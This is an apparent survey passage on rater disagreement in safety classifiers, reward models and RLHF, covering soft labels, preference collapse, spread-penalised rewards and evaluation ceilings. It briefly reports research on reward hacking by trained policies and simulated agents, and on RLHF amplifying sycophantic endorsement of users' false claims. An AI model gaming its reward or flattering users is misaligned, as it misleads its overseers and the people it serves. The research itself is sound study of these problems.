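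p²(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²] = p

Even a perfect classifier would be less accurate on disputed posts than on unanimous ones. On posts that divide people 60/40, a classifier that knew the population's exact split would match the panel's majority only 60% of the time. The three models scored between 55% and 61% on the boundary, so they may be close to the best possible score, but we can't tell without more raters per post.

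This can't explain the whole pattern, because the models do far better on disputed posts that most raters labeled hateful than on those that most labeled offensive. They also gave roughly 12% to 15% of disputed posts a label that no rater had chosen, judging by the reported shares of predictions that matched the majority and minority labels.

Averaging the separate heads' predictions may have worsened their results. "Offensive" lies between the point where offensiveness starts and the point where hatefulness starts, and raters differ on where to put both. If 36 of 100 heads confidently classify a post as hateful, 30 as offensive and 34 as normal, the average favors "hateful". Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can also hide minority views that individual heads have learned.

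Only the last row of the table is about gradation. The researchers treat the lower confidence as better calibration, and a wrong prediction made with 0.495 confidence is less misleading than one made with 0.710. But they don't report the models' confidence on unanimous posts, so the models could have become less sure of everything, as reward models did with soft labels. They also don't directly compare the models' probabilities with the share of raters who chose each label.

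HateXplain also records which words each rater marked as the reason for their label. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of raters who gave a boundary post different labels, dividing the number of words both marked by the number at least one marked. The result was above 0.5 for 58% of the pairs, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. This suggests that many raters noticed the same insult but disagreed about how bad it was, though raters have little else to mark in a short post with one slur. Jimoh and colleagues learned something similar by talking to their three raters afterwards. All three had noticed the same signs of sarcasm but needed different amounts of evidence to call a text sarcastic, and they had applied that label to 41%, 46% and 31% of the texts.

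### Predicting individual raters

A separate head for each rater can learn only from that rater's labels and cannot predict a new rater's answers. Jury learning can use what raters have in common. Muhumuza and colleagues could not test jury learning because HateXplain has no information about who the raters were.

In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, five people rated each text for toxicity from 0 to 4. Each person rated 20 texts and answered questions about themselves and their experience of toxic content. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) used these data to predict individual ratings in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*. Their best model was off by 0.75 points on average when it had only the text. With the rater's demographics, survey answers and other ratings, the error fell to 0.61, which equalled the best earlier result, from the researchers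 who introduced jury learning.

Jaggi and colleagues also tried learning a separate representation of each rater from scratch, but this hardly reduced the error. That is unsurprising, since they had only 20 ratings per person. Some of the HateXplain heads had not many more. Knowing something about the raters evidently helps to predict their ratings. But the experiment scored each prediction separately, so it doesn't show whether a predicted jury would split in the same proportions as a real one. If the model's predictions for every lenient rater are slightly too close to the average, the predicted jury will disagree less than the real one.

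### The case for soft labels

Singh and colleagues argued in November 2025 that when raters have good reasons to disagree, the share of raters choosing each label is the correct training target, not a noisy estimate of a single right answer. To test this, they trained small networks on either majority labels or these shares (soft labels), using the same fixed text or image representations. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

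| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL from the raters' shares, majority labels | KL from the raters' shares, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (pairs of sentences) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Harder photographs from CIFAR-10H | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

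Soft labels brought the predicted probabilities closer to the raters' shares on all three datasets. They improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI, and the small differences on the other two could be due to chance. The reductions in KL divergence in Singh and colleagues' table average about 20%. They report an average of 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone.

The networks' uncertainty also matched the raters' disagreement more closely, with the correlation between their entropies rising from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs. This is better evidence for a graded boundary than a fall in average confidence, because lowering confidence equally on every item would probably not raise the correlation. The ChaosNLI correlation is still weak, since 0.28 means that the network's uncertainty accounts for about 8% of the variation in the raters' disagreement.

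The experiment omits an obvious baseline, a network trained on majority labels and then adjusted with temperature scaling. Adding it would take a few minutes and might close part of the gap in KL, though probably less of the gap in correlation. Singh and colleagues also suggest that the benefit grows with the number of votes. The correlations fit this, but the KL results do not, because the reduction in KL was smallest on ChaosNLI, which has the most votes per item.

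These results are consistent with the HateXplain experiment, since soft labels usually left accuracy unchanged in both. Singh and colleagues also measured how far the classifier's predictions were from the share of raters who chose each label, and most of the benefit appeared in that measure.

### Bielik Guard

Some developers already train guard models on split labels. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes two small classifiers for Polish texts. More than 1,500 volunteers labeled 6,885 texts, with seven or eight ratings per text on average. For each of five categories, such as hate and self-harm, the classifiers are trained to predict the percentage of raters who assigned the text to that category. The developers let users choose the cutoff.

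To test the classifiers, though, they had to set cut-offs. They counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of raters had put it there, and they counted the classifier's answer as yes if its score passed 0.5. Because these cut-offs differ, a classifier can match the raters' split and still be marked wrong. If four of seven raters (57%) call a text hateful and the classifier outputs 0.57, the test counts its answer as a false alarm.

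On 4,590 test texts, the larger classifier had an F1 of 0.791 across all categories. It did best on sexual content (0.915) and worst on hate (0.667). Wróbel and colleagues attribute the low hate score to the subjectivity of hate speech labels. The mismatched cut-offs may also have lowered it, if more texts in that category fall between 50% and 60%.

The developers also report a root mean squared error of 0.122, presumably measured against the percentages. Most texts don't belong to most categories, and a score near zero is easy to get right there, so the overall error can be low even if the other errors are large. If the classifier were exactly right on 80% of its scores, an overall error of 0.122 would mean an error of 0.27 on the rest. Some of that error would come from sampling only seven or eight raters. The evaluation doesn't break down the error by the raters' percentages, which would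 show how well the classifier handles texts between 40% and 60%.

In a second test, the researchers ran several guard models on 3,000 prompts from Polish users. About 78% of the smaller Bielik classifier's alerts were correct, compared with 11% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with each judged by its own definition of unsafe content. People checked only prompts that at least one classifier had flagged, so the number of unsafe prompts that all of them missed is unknown. Two people judged each flagged prompt and a third settled disagreements, so this test also used hard labels.

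The results show that a classifier trained on percentages can work well enough to deploy, with few false alarms. The developers left the comparison with hard labels for future work, so it's unclear from these results whether the percentages are the reason.

### Classifiers with a middle class

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", in addition to "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness may depend on the context or the application. Qwen, the developer, presents the label as a way to adjust strictness, because a site can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

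Few items in the training data had this label to begin with, so the developers created more:

1. They divided the training data into halves.
2. On one half, they trained a strict model that tended to answer "unsafe" and a loose one that tended to answer "safe", by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Both models labeled the other half, and items on which they conflicted became "controversial".
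4. The developers repeated this with the halves exchanged, and then used a larger model to correct errors in the labels.

The paper says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but also that the strict model was the one with extra safe examples, so one of these statements must be reversed.

The strict and loose models behave roughly like two cut-offs on one scale, and "controversial" is the band between them. The width of the band depends on the proportions the developers chose. None of these steps uses disagreement among human raters, so an item may fall in the band because it is unusual or badly worded. An item that people disagree about may also fall outside the band if the original labels for similar items all agreed.

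The label does help with benchmarks that define "unsafe" differently. The largest model's F1 on Aegis, a set of prompts, was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, while on ToxicChat it was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The reported average of 90.0 for English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard model. A site that knows how strict it wants to be can benefit from choosing a mode, but it won't have benchmark labels to show which mode scores better.

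The three intermediate levels in SafeAtlas-VL also come from disagreement among models. For requests and responses, Wang and colleagues assigned each combination of the three guard models' answers a level based on how often items with that combination were unsafe in two existing datasets. Qwen3Guard is one of the guard models, so its middle label is one source of the middle levels. For images, they used two general-purpose models and discarded every image on which the two conflicted, which probably removed many of the borderline ones.

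They trained their new guard on softened levels, so an item at level three also counts a little towards levels two and four. But the amount of softening is the same whether or not all three guards agreed on an item, so it carries no information about the extent of their disagreement.

Five people assigned levels to 600 items. The original labels matched the most common human answer on 52.5% of items, and the new guard's predictions matched it on 59.8%. The guard may have smoothed out some of the noise in its training labels. But these match rates don't show whether the five people disagreed most about the items in the middle.

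### Do models disagree about the same items as people?

Developers who build a middle category from items on which models disagree could defend it as a cheap substitute for asking many raters. This would work only if models disagreed on the same items as people do. Developers who want soft labels would also need the models to disagree about as much as people do.

Model raters probably disagree too little. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of model raters gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and they cite earlier work which found that models disagree less than people on safety tasks. For this reason, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) recommends separately measuring whether predicted disagreement rises and falls with human disagreement and how far the predicted shares are from the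 human ones. Suppose people split 60/40 on one comment and 80/20 on another, while models split 95/5 and 99/1. The models correctly show more disagreement on the first comment, but soft labels based on their votes would make both look nearly settled.

The best evidence that the same items are at least hard for both models and people comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated a yes-or-no labeling task from each of 14 published studies, with 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models and the three researchers labeled the texts using the same written instructions, and crowd workers labeled them too. The models disagreed more about texts that the researchers also disagreed about. Clarifying a vague set of instructions made people agree more with each other and with the models, which suggests that unclear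 texts and rules caused some of the disagreement among both models and people.

This may not carry over to toxicity. The three researchers were doctoral students with similar training, and they were applying a written definition, so their disagreements may be weak evidence about cases where people apply the same words but have different values. Models may miss that kind of disagreement, since in the earlier comparison on individual images, the models were unanimous on most of those that divided people.

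Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, built a system that generates images near the edge of a written content rule and looks for those on which a classifier and three model raters disagree. Two trained experts judged 100 images from this process and 100 from one that ignored disagreement, without knowing which were which. They disagreed with each other on 24 of the images chosen using model disagreement and 17 of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 18 percentage points, so using model disagreement may have made no difference. The three model raters were separate runs of the same model, which limits how differently they could judge an image.

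Model disagreement was still useful for finding examples. When Liu and colleagues added four similar images from the disputed pool to a classifier's prompt, it missed 24.5% of the unsafe images in a benchmark, compared with 29.7% when the added images came from the ordinary pool. This doesn't establish that people would disagree about the images in the disputed pool, because people can find an image easy to classify even when a model doesn't. A test would need roughly 500 images from each process to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven points between the experts' rates.

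## What happens to a language model trained on rewards that hide disagreement?

When developers train a language model, called the policy, on a reward model's scores, the policy can learn to almost always give the kind of response that only a slight majority of raters prefer. This happens even when the reward model's margins exactly match the split among raters, so a better reward model can't solve the problem on its own.

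### How training amplifies a split

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy π begins as a copy of an existing model π₀. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses y. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, which helps keep it from drifting into strange text that the reward model overrates. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

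To find the best policy, let π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression above then equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first part doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often and the reward model has learned a 60/40 split, which means a margin of 0.41. If β is 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the margin by ten, so the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A about 98% of the time. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

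| What the reward model learned from | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.1 | Share of A at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 51/49 split | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| A 60/40 split | 60% | 98.3% | Almost 100% |
| A 60/40 split, reduced to the majority votes of three-person panels | 65% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| An 80/20 split | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

Majority labels worsen this because they widen the difference in reward between two answers before training multiplies it. At β = 0.1, an answer that 40% of people prefer appears about once in 59 responses if the reward is calibrated, and about once in 448 if the reward is learned from three-person majority labels. A reward model that has memorised its hard labels may produce much larger differences.

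Setting β to 1 reproduces the 60/40 split only because the two answers started out equally likely. If the starting model had given A 30% of the time, the policy would give it 39% of the time. A β of 1 would also preserve raters' mistakes. If 10% of raters chose a wrong answer by accident, the policy would still give that answer 10% of the time.

Developers can also skip the training and use best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The size of the margin between scores doesn't affect which response is picked. Suppose A scores higher than B, the model is equally likely to write either, and N is 4. B is then picked only when all four responses are B, which happens about 6% of the time. That figure is the same whether people prefer A by 51/49 or 99/1, so training the reward model on soft labels doesn't help unless it changes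 which answer scores higher.

### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". It occurs when a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. Earlier work had often blamed such losses on reward models that were too simple or had too little data. Xiao and colleagues show that the bias persists even with an "oracle" reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly.

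Later writers use the term "preference collapse" differently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, uses it for the result of training without a KL penalty, when the policy gives only the highest-scoring answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) applies it more broadly to optimisation that narrows a policy's behaviour although the reward supports a wider range of responses. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, trace the bias to the KL penalty. The formula reconciles these accounts. Removing the penalty makes the collapse complete, but a penalty of the usual size doesn't prevent it, and it pulls the policy towards the starting model's distribution of answers instead of the raters' split.

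Slocum and colleagues therefore divide the penalty into two parts with separate weights:

E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀)

The entropy term H(π) rewards varied responses, and the cross-entropy term H(π, π₀) penalises text that the starting model would rarely write. The ordinary KL penalty gives both terms the same weight. If the entropy term instead has weight α and the cross-entropy term has weight β, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) e^(r(y)/α). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a reward fitted to a 60/40 split in favour of A produces a 58/42 policy, even when the starting model gave A only 30% of the time.

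Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy term alone, so that the policy matches the reward model's preference shares exactly. Because the entropy term also encourages nonsense, in practice they apply the method only to responses that resemble natural language.

### Evidence from trained models

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, but developers often stop well before it. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early can limit the bias but not remove it, because the policy is still moving towards a skewed target.

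They tested their method on two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured the KL divergence between each trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model. Ordinary RLHF left divergences of 2.23 and 1.16, and the entropy method reduced them to 1.57 and 0.68. This confirms that a policy trained the ordinary way doesn't match the preference shares its own reward model implies. The test doesn't compare the policy with people's preferences. If the reward model has already lost the split between people, a policy that matches it more closely won't recover that split.

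Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons but has the same ideal solution as training with a separate reward model. Asked for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model often reused the doctor's name and the family relationship. Sampling at a higher temperature made the stories more varied but filled them with non-words. Doubling the weight on entropy relative to cross-entropy added a similar amount of variety with much less damage. They also report that models trained with their method solved more of the difficult math problems when given several attempts, perhaps because a less varied model keeps trying the same approach.

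These results are good evidence that preference training narrows what a model writes. They are weaker evidence that it shrinks minority opinions in the way the formula predicts, because repeated names and plots don't correspond to any measured split among raters. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. That fits the prediction but doesn't establish that reward training caused the skew.

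Amplification can also be useful. If raters split 60/40 because some of them made mistakes, a policy that gives the better answer 98% of the time corrects those errors, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues found that their method performed best between the usual penalty and full proportionality. They suggest noise as one reason, since raters disagreed about 37% of the time in their dataset, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error.

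Training also amplifies biases that raters share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes raters who favor responses that endorse a user's false claim. Under light training, these responses become more common if their average reward is higher than that of responses that correct the user. This can fail to hold even if raters prefer the endorsing response in most pairs, because the average also depends on the size of the differences in reward.

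### Policies trained with distributional rewards

Researchers have also used two of the reward models that predict a spread of values to train policies. Fang and colleagues, who fix the scale of the spread with two thresholds, used their three-billion-parameter reward models to train a one-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO on 20,000 samples. They also tried best-of-N selection. They used another reward model, UltraRM-13b, to score the responses to 500 held-out prompts.

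Fang and colleagues' models outperformed all the baselines in best-of-N selection and kept performing well throughout PPO training. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give figures for the size of the gains. Among the baselines, Bradley-Terry models trained on soft labels, Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels, and a plain mean-and-variance model performed similarly in best-of-N selection. Under PPO, the majority-label model and the plain mean-and-variance model quickly got worse, which they attribute to reward hacking, meaning that the policy found responses that the reward model overrated.

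The derivation suggests a partial explanation. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also responds to their size. In PPO, doubling every margin has the same effect as halving β. Majority labels produce larger margins, so they change the policy more. The plain mean-and-variance model has no fixed scale, so its scores could also change the policy too much. Tuning β separately for each reward model would test this explanation. If the gap closed, the benefit would have come from changing the policy less, not from representing disagreement.

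Wang and colleagues, who built the diffusion reward model, trained Tulu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, with three different rewards. They report results on two benchmarks, both of which use a language model as the judge.

| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 74.8 |

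ArmoRM is the fairest comparison because it shares the diffusion model's training data and underlying language model. On MT-Bench, the gain is 3.3 points over ArmoRM and 1.2 over FsfairX. The Arena-Hard scores are all close to zero, so the rise to 2.0 means little in practice, and the scores come without margins of error.

For standard RLHF, Wang and colleagues average the diffusion model's samples into a single score. The formula would amplify an average reward like any other, so this experiment suggests that the diffusion model is a somewhat better source of scores, but not that the policy retained more of the raters' disagreement. Fang and colleagues' test doesn't show that the policy retained more disagreement either, because a policy that gives everyone the same answer could also get a higher average score from UltraRM.

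### Lowering the reward where the spread is wide

A developer can make the policy respond to disagreement by subtracting some of the spread from the reward:

score = μ − λs

Here μ is the mean predicted reward, s is its standard deviation, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalized score is a lower confidence bound. Suppose response A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and response B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If λ is 0.4, A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.3, so B scores higher despite its lower mean.

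Wang and colleagues tested this rule with λ = 0.4 in best-of-N selection. It improved results in all nine settings they report, by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. For example, with 32 candidates on one benchmark, the score rose from 57.64 to 57.80. Fang and colleagues found that ranking responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward worked better than ranking them by a higher one. When the predicted reward follows a bell curve, the two rules are the same, and a λ of 0.4 corresponds to the 34th percentile.

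The spread was more useful for choosing which decisions to set aside. Wang and colleagues estimated how likely the runner-up was to beat the winner and set aside the most uncertain 30% of decisions. Accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 points on questions with correct answers and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. They don't report testing whether an ordinary reward model would gain as much by setting aside the decisions with the smallest margins. On a math problem, a wide spread presumably reflects the model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among people, since taste has little to do with whether a solution is right.

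A rule that separates these two kinds of doubt comes from Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. It divides the estimated value of an action instead of subtracting from it:

J = μ / (1 + λ(a·s_m + b·s_h))

In this formula, s_m is the disagreement among several copies of the value estimate, s_h is the disagreement among raters, and a and b are their weights. With λ = 2 and both weights at 0.5, an action with a value of 4, s_m = 1 and s_h = 3 scores only 0.8.

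Singha tested the rule on simulated robots and on agents moving around a grid, not on language models. Some squares of the grid were traps, which gave a tempting reward but were penalised by the true objective. On the largest grid, an ordinary agent made about 4,290 visits to traps in the last 100 rounds of training, while an agent using the rule made 274, a reduction of 93.6%. The average observed reward also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha attributes this drop to avoiding the traps, but reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, so the agent using the rule may often have missed the goal too. On the smallest grid, the agent using the rule had a better true return than the ordinary agent, but it was still negative (−4.0 against −19.8).

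Rater disagreement was a less useful signal than model disagreement. On the smallest grid, the ordinary agent made 16 trap visits per round late in training. Discounting for rater disagreement alone reduced this to 9, for model disagreement alone to 4, and for both to about zero.

Singha also simulated the three raters and programmed them to diverge at the traps. One gave steady, cautious ratings, one gave the traps moderately favorable ratings, and one rated them erratically. This design made disagreement a reliable sign of a bad reward. When people compare a long answer with a short one, disagreement may only reflect different tastes.

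Dividing also makes negative scores less negative, so a bad response that raters disagree about could outscore a slightly better one that they agree on. With the settings above, a disputed response at −4 would become −0.8 and beat an undisputed one at −2. Singha's guarantees assume positive values, but a Bradley-Terry reward model has no natural zero, and adding a constant to all its scores before dividing could change which response wins. Subtracting the spread instead avoids this.

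### Dropping disputed responses

A developer can keep a disputed response from influencing training instead of lowering its reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) do this in *Judging the Judges*, where language models rate responses against a written rubric. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

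Two judges rate each response on a scale from 1 to L, and the software calculates

d = (higher rating − lower rating) / (L − 1)

If d exceeds a threshold τ, the software replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses to that prompt. With τ at 0.30 on a five-point scale, this happens when the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points. The response's reward is then average, so the response contributes nothing to the update. Training may still make disputed responses rarer, because a policy's probabilities add up to 1 and making good undisputed responses more likely leaves less probability for the others.

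Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. They also gave a judge more weight when its probabilities were concentrated on one rating.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Both judges, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
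| Both judges, weighted by confidence, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

Combining the judges helped only when the software also dropped disputed responses. Another pair, Gemini and DeepSeek, followed the same pattern. Plain averaging gave 0.307, below DeepSeek alone, and dropping disputed responses raised this to 0.347. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406. The difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

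GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, which could favor policies it had helped to train, but a judge from another company ranked the combined method first too. A larger concern is that scores did not change steadily with the threshold for dropping responses. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of responses dropped, 0.330 with 5% dropped and 0.251 with 14% dropped. This pattern is hard to explain unless scores vary a good deal between training runs. The HealthBench confidence intervals cover only the choice of test prompts, so the gain from 0.339 to 0.364 is less certain than it looks.

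Liu and colleagues warn that dropping disputed responses may discard cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other missed. A policy would then learn nothing from a dangerous medical answer that one judge rated 5 and the other rated 1. Subtracting the spread between the ratings would at least lower that answer's reward.

### Does penalising spread favor bland answers?

Subtracting the spread also penalizes answers that are merely controversial. Suppose every rater gives a bland answer 3 out of 5, while half give a more opinionated answer a 5 and half give it a 2. The opinionated answer has a higher average, 3.5, but its standard deviation is 1.5. With λ at 0.4, its score drops to 2.9, below the bland answer's 3.

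Training then amplifies this small difference. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a policy trained on the averages gives the opinionated answer 99% of the time, and one trained on the penalised scores gives the bland answer 73% of the time. If λ is 1, the second policy almost always gives the bland answer. Neither policy comes close to serving both groups of raters, and the penalty mostly changes which group is served poorly.

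A developer might still want the penalty, since low ratings can come from the few people who noticed that a confident answer is wrong. But the standard deviation is the same whether half the raters found an answer false or half found it too blunt, so the rule penalizes an unpopular opinion as if it were a hazard. The experiments above can't show how often this matters, because none of them includes a controversial answer that should not be penalized. They score responses with another reward model, benchmarks that designate a best response, or traps designed to be bad.

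### Several policies instead of one

Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate policy on each member of an ensemble of reward functions, weighted so that together they vote as the raters do. Amplification then does little harm to the overall split. If members with 60% of the weight prefer the blunt answer, their policies may give it every time, while the other policies always give the gentle one. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use such a set:

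- Query every policy and show the user the range of answers, or combine them into one statement.
- Choose the policy that best fits a preference the user has declared.
- Pick a policy at random for each request, in proportion to its weight.

Random selection preserves the split between two answers, but it may satisfy fewer people than always giving the more popular one. If 60% of users want the blunt answer and 40% the gentle one, picking at random in those proportions gives 52% of users what they want (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always giving the blunt answer satisfies 60%. Variety is more valuable for stories or brainstorming, where the same person asks many times. For ordinary advice, letting users choose would be better, if they can say what they want. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of policies to one for each user, partly because extreme personalization could create echo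 chambers.

They also accept that on highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or even a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views. But they warn that relying too much on such answers makes a model less useful, and that an apparently neutral answer can hide a bias in how it frames the issue.

The proposal is largely untested as a way of training language models. Halpern and colleagues trained no policies. Their reward models ranked the same responses differently, which suggests that policies trained on those models would differ too. This doesn't show that users would like having several policies, or that the policies would remain equally competent after full training.

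## What do evaluation scores mean when the human labels are split?

If 60% of raters call the potholes comment toxic, a classifier that labels it toxic agrees with 60% of them, and no other label would agree with more. A classifier or reward model can therefore score well below 100% without making avoidable mistakes. To interpret its score, we need to know the highest score those human labels allow.

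### The agreement ceiling

The highest possible agreement on one item is the share of raters who chose the most common answer. The highest possible agreement on a test set is the average of these shares. Here is an invented test set of five comments.

| Comment | Raters who call it toxic | Raters who agree with the best single answer | Chance that two raters agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
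| Death threat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Personal insult | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Joke that quotes a slur | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Potholes comment | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| Thank-you note | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The ceiling is 84%. A classifier that always gives the majority's answer scores 84% against individual raters and 100% against the majority labels.

The two ways of scoring also weight mistakes differently. Against individual raters, a classifier scores 80% if its only mistake is to pass the potholes comment and 64% if its only mistake is to pass the death threat. Against the majority labels, it scores 80% in both cases.

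A classifier can agree with raters more than they agree with each other, because it can always give the popular answer, while some raters don't. The average agreement between raters, 78% here, is therefore not a ceiling on the classifier's agreement with them, though people often treat it as one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, demonstrated this with two simulated raters whose chance of saying yes followed the same curve as in the Rasch model. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 items, half labeled by each rater, and tested it on 100 items that both had labeled. Its average F1 against the raters was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the raters.

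Even when the two raters had different cut-offs, the classifier could still agree with them more often than they agreed with each other if it had most of the information they used. So a classifier that matches the agreement between raters may still have room to improve.

### How close are reward models to the ceiling?

Zhang and colleagues scored reward models against every rater's vote, so the ceiling applies to their results. Apart from one weak baseline, the models matched 64% to 66% of votes on MultiPref and 66% to 68% on HelpSteer2. These scores are not far below the ceiling, although they look poor for a task on which guessing gets 50%.

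It is hard to say exactly how far reward models' scores are from the ceiling set by rater disagreement. Halpern and colleagues found that this ceiling, the average majority share, was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2. No reward model should be able to beat it, so another study's score of 66% on MultiPref suggests that the two studies used different samples or counted votes differently. Leaving out tied votes, for example, would raise both the ceiling and the scores.

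A majority share based on a few votes also overestimates the ceiling. If three raters tossed coins instead of reading the responses, the majority share would average 75%, but no answer could be expected to match more than half of all tosses. HelpSteer2's 74% is therefore probably too high. The best reward model's 68%, measured on votes it had not seen, is too low unless the model always picked the more popular response. If both studies counted ties the same way, the ceiling would lie between the two figures.

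Split labels lower the highest score a model can reach, and they also shrink the differences between models' scores. On pairs that split 60/40, a reward model that picks the more popular response 90% of the time agrees with 58% of votes, and one that picks it 80% of the time agrees with 56%. The ten-point difference in how often they pick the more popular response becomes a two-point difference in score, which sampling error can easily hide.

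Leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes have a similar weakness. In February 2026, MIT News reported that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which model ranks first. This can happen when users are almost evenly divided. If one chatbot beats another by 5,050 votes to 4,950, deleting 101 of the winner's votes, or about 1% of the total, reverses the result.

### Disagreement deconvolution

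Models for one of Jigsaw's toxicity classification contests had an AUROC of 0.95, which means that they scored a toxic comment higher than a non-toxic one 95% of the time. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that this figure made the problem look closer to solved than it was, because it compared the models with a single combined label per comment. They wanted to know how many people would agree with a classifier's decision.

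Some votes are slips, so counting the raw votes would not answer this. Gordon and colleagues tried to estimate each rater's "primary label", the one the rater would give most often if asked about the same comment many times. For this they needed the flip rate, the chance that any one vote differs from the rater's primary label.

In many datasets, developers repeat some questions to check that raters are paying attention, which also lets them estimate the flip rate. If each vote has an independent chance f of being a flip, a rater's two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2f(1 − f). If 18% of repeated answers differ, f is 10%. For datasets without repeated questions, Gordon and colleagues approximate the flip rate by applying singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the table of every rater's answers.

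A simplified version, with the same flip rate for everyone, shows how the correction works. If a share q of raters have "toxic" as their primary label, the share who vote "toxic" is

p = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f

and solving for q gives

q = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

Correcting for a 10% flip rate makes a 90/10 split unanimous but changes a 60/40 split only to 62.5/37.5, so it removes scattered dissent and leaves real division almost unchanged.

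Gordon and colleagues compared each prediction with the raters' primary labels instead of one combined label. For the toxicity task, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73. Even a classifier that reproduced every combined label would score only 0.73. The same correction made little difference to older tasks such as recognising objects in photographs.

Part of the explanation may be that people disagree most about comments that somebody finds offensive. Gordon and colleagues cite a collection of about 24,000 tweets with 92% reported agreement. A majority of raters called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all raters did so for only 1.3%. Overall agreement could still be high because most of the tweets were not hate speech. AUROC gives the toxic class as much weight as the non-toxic class, however rare toxic comments are, so disagreement about toxic comments lowers the score considerably.

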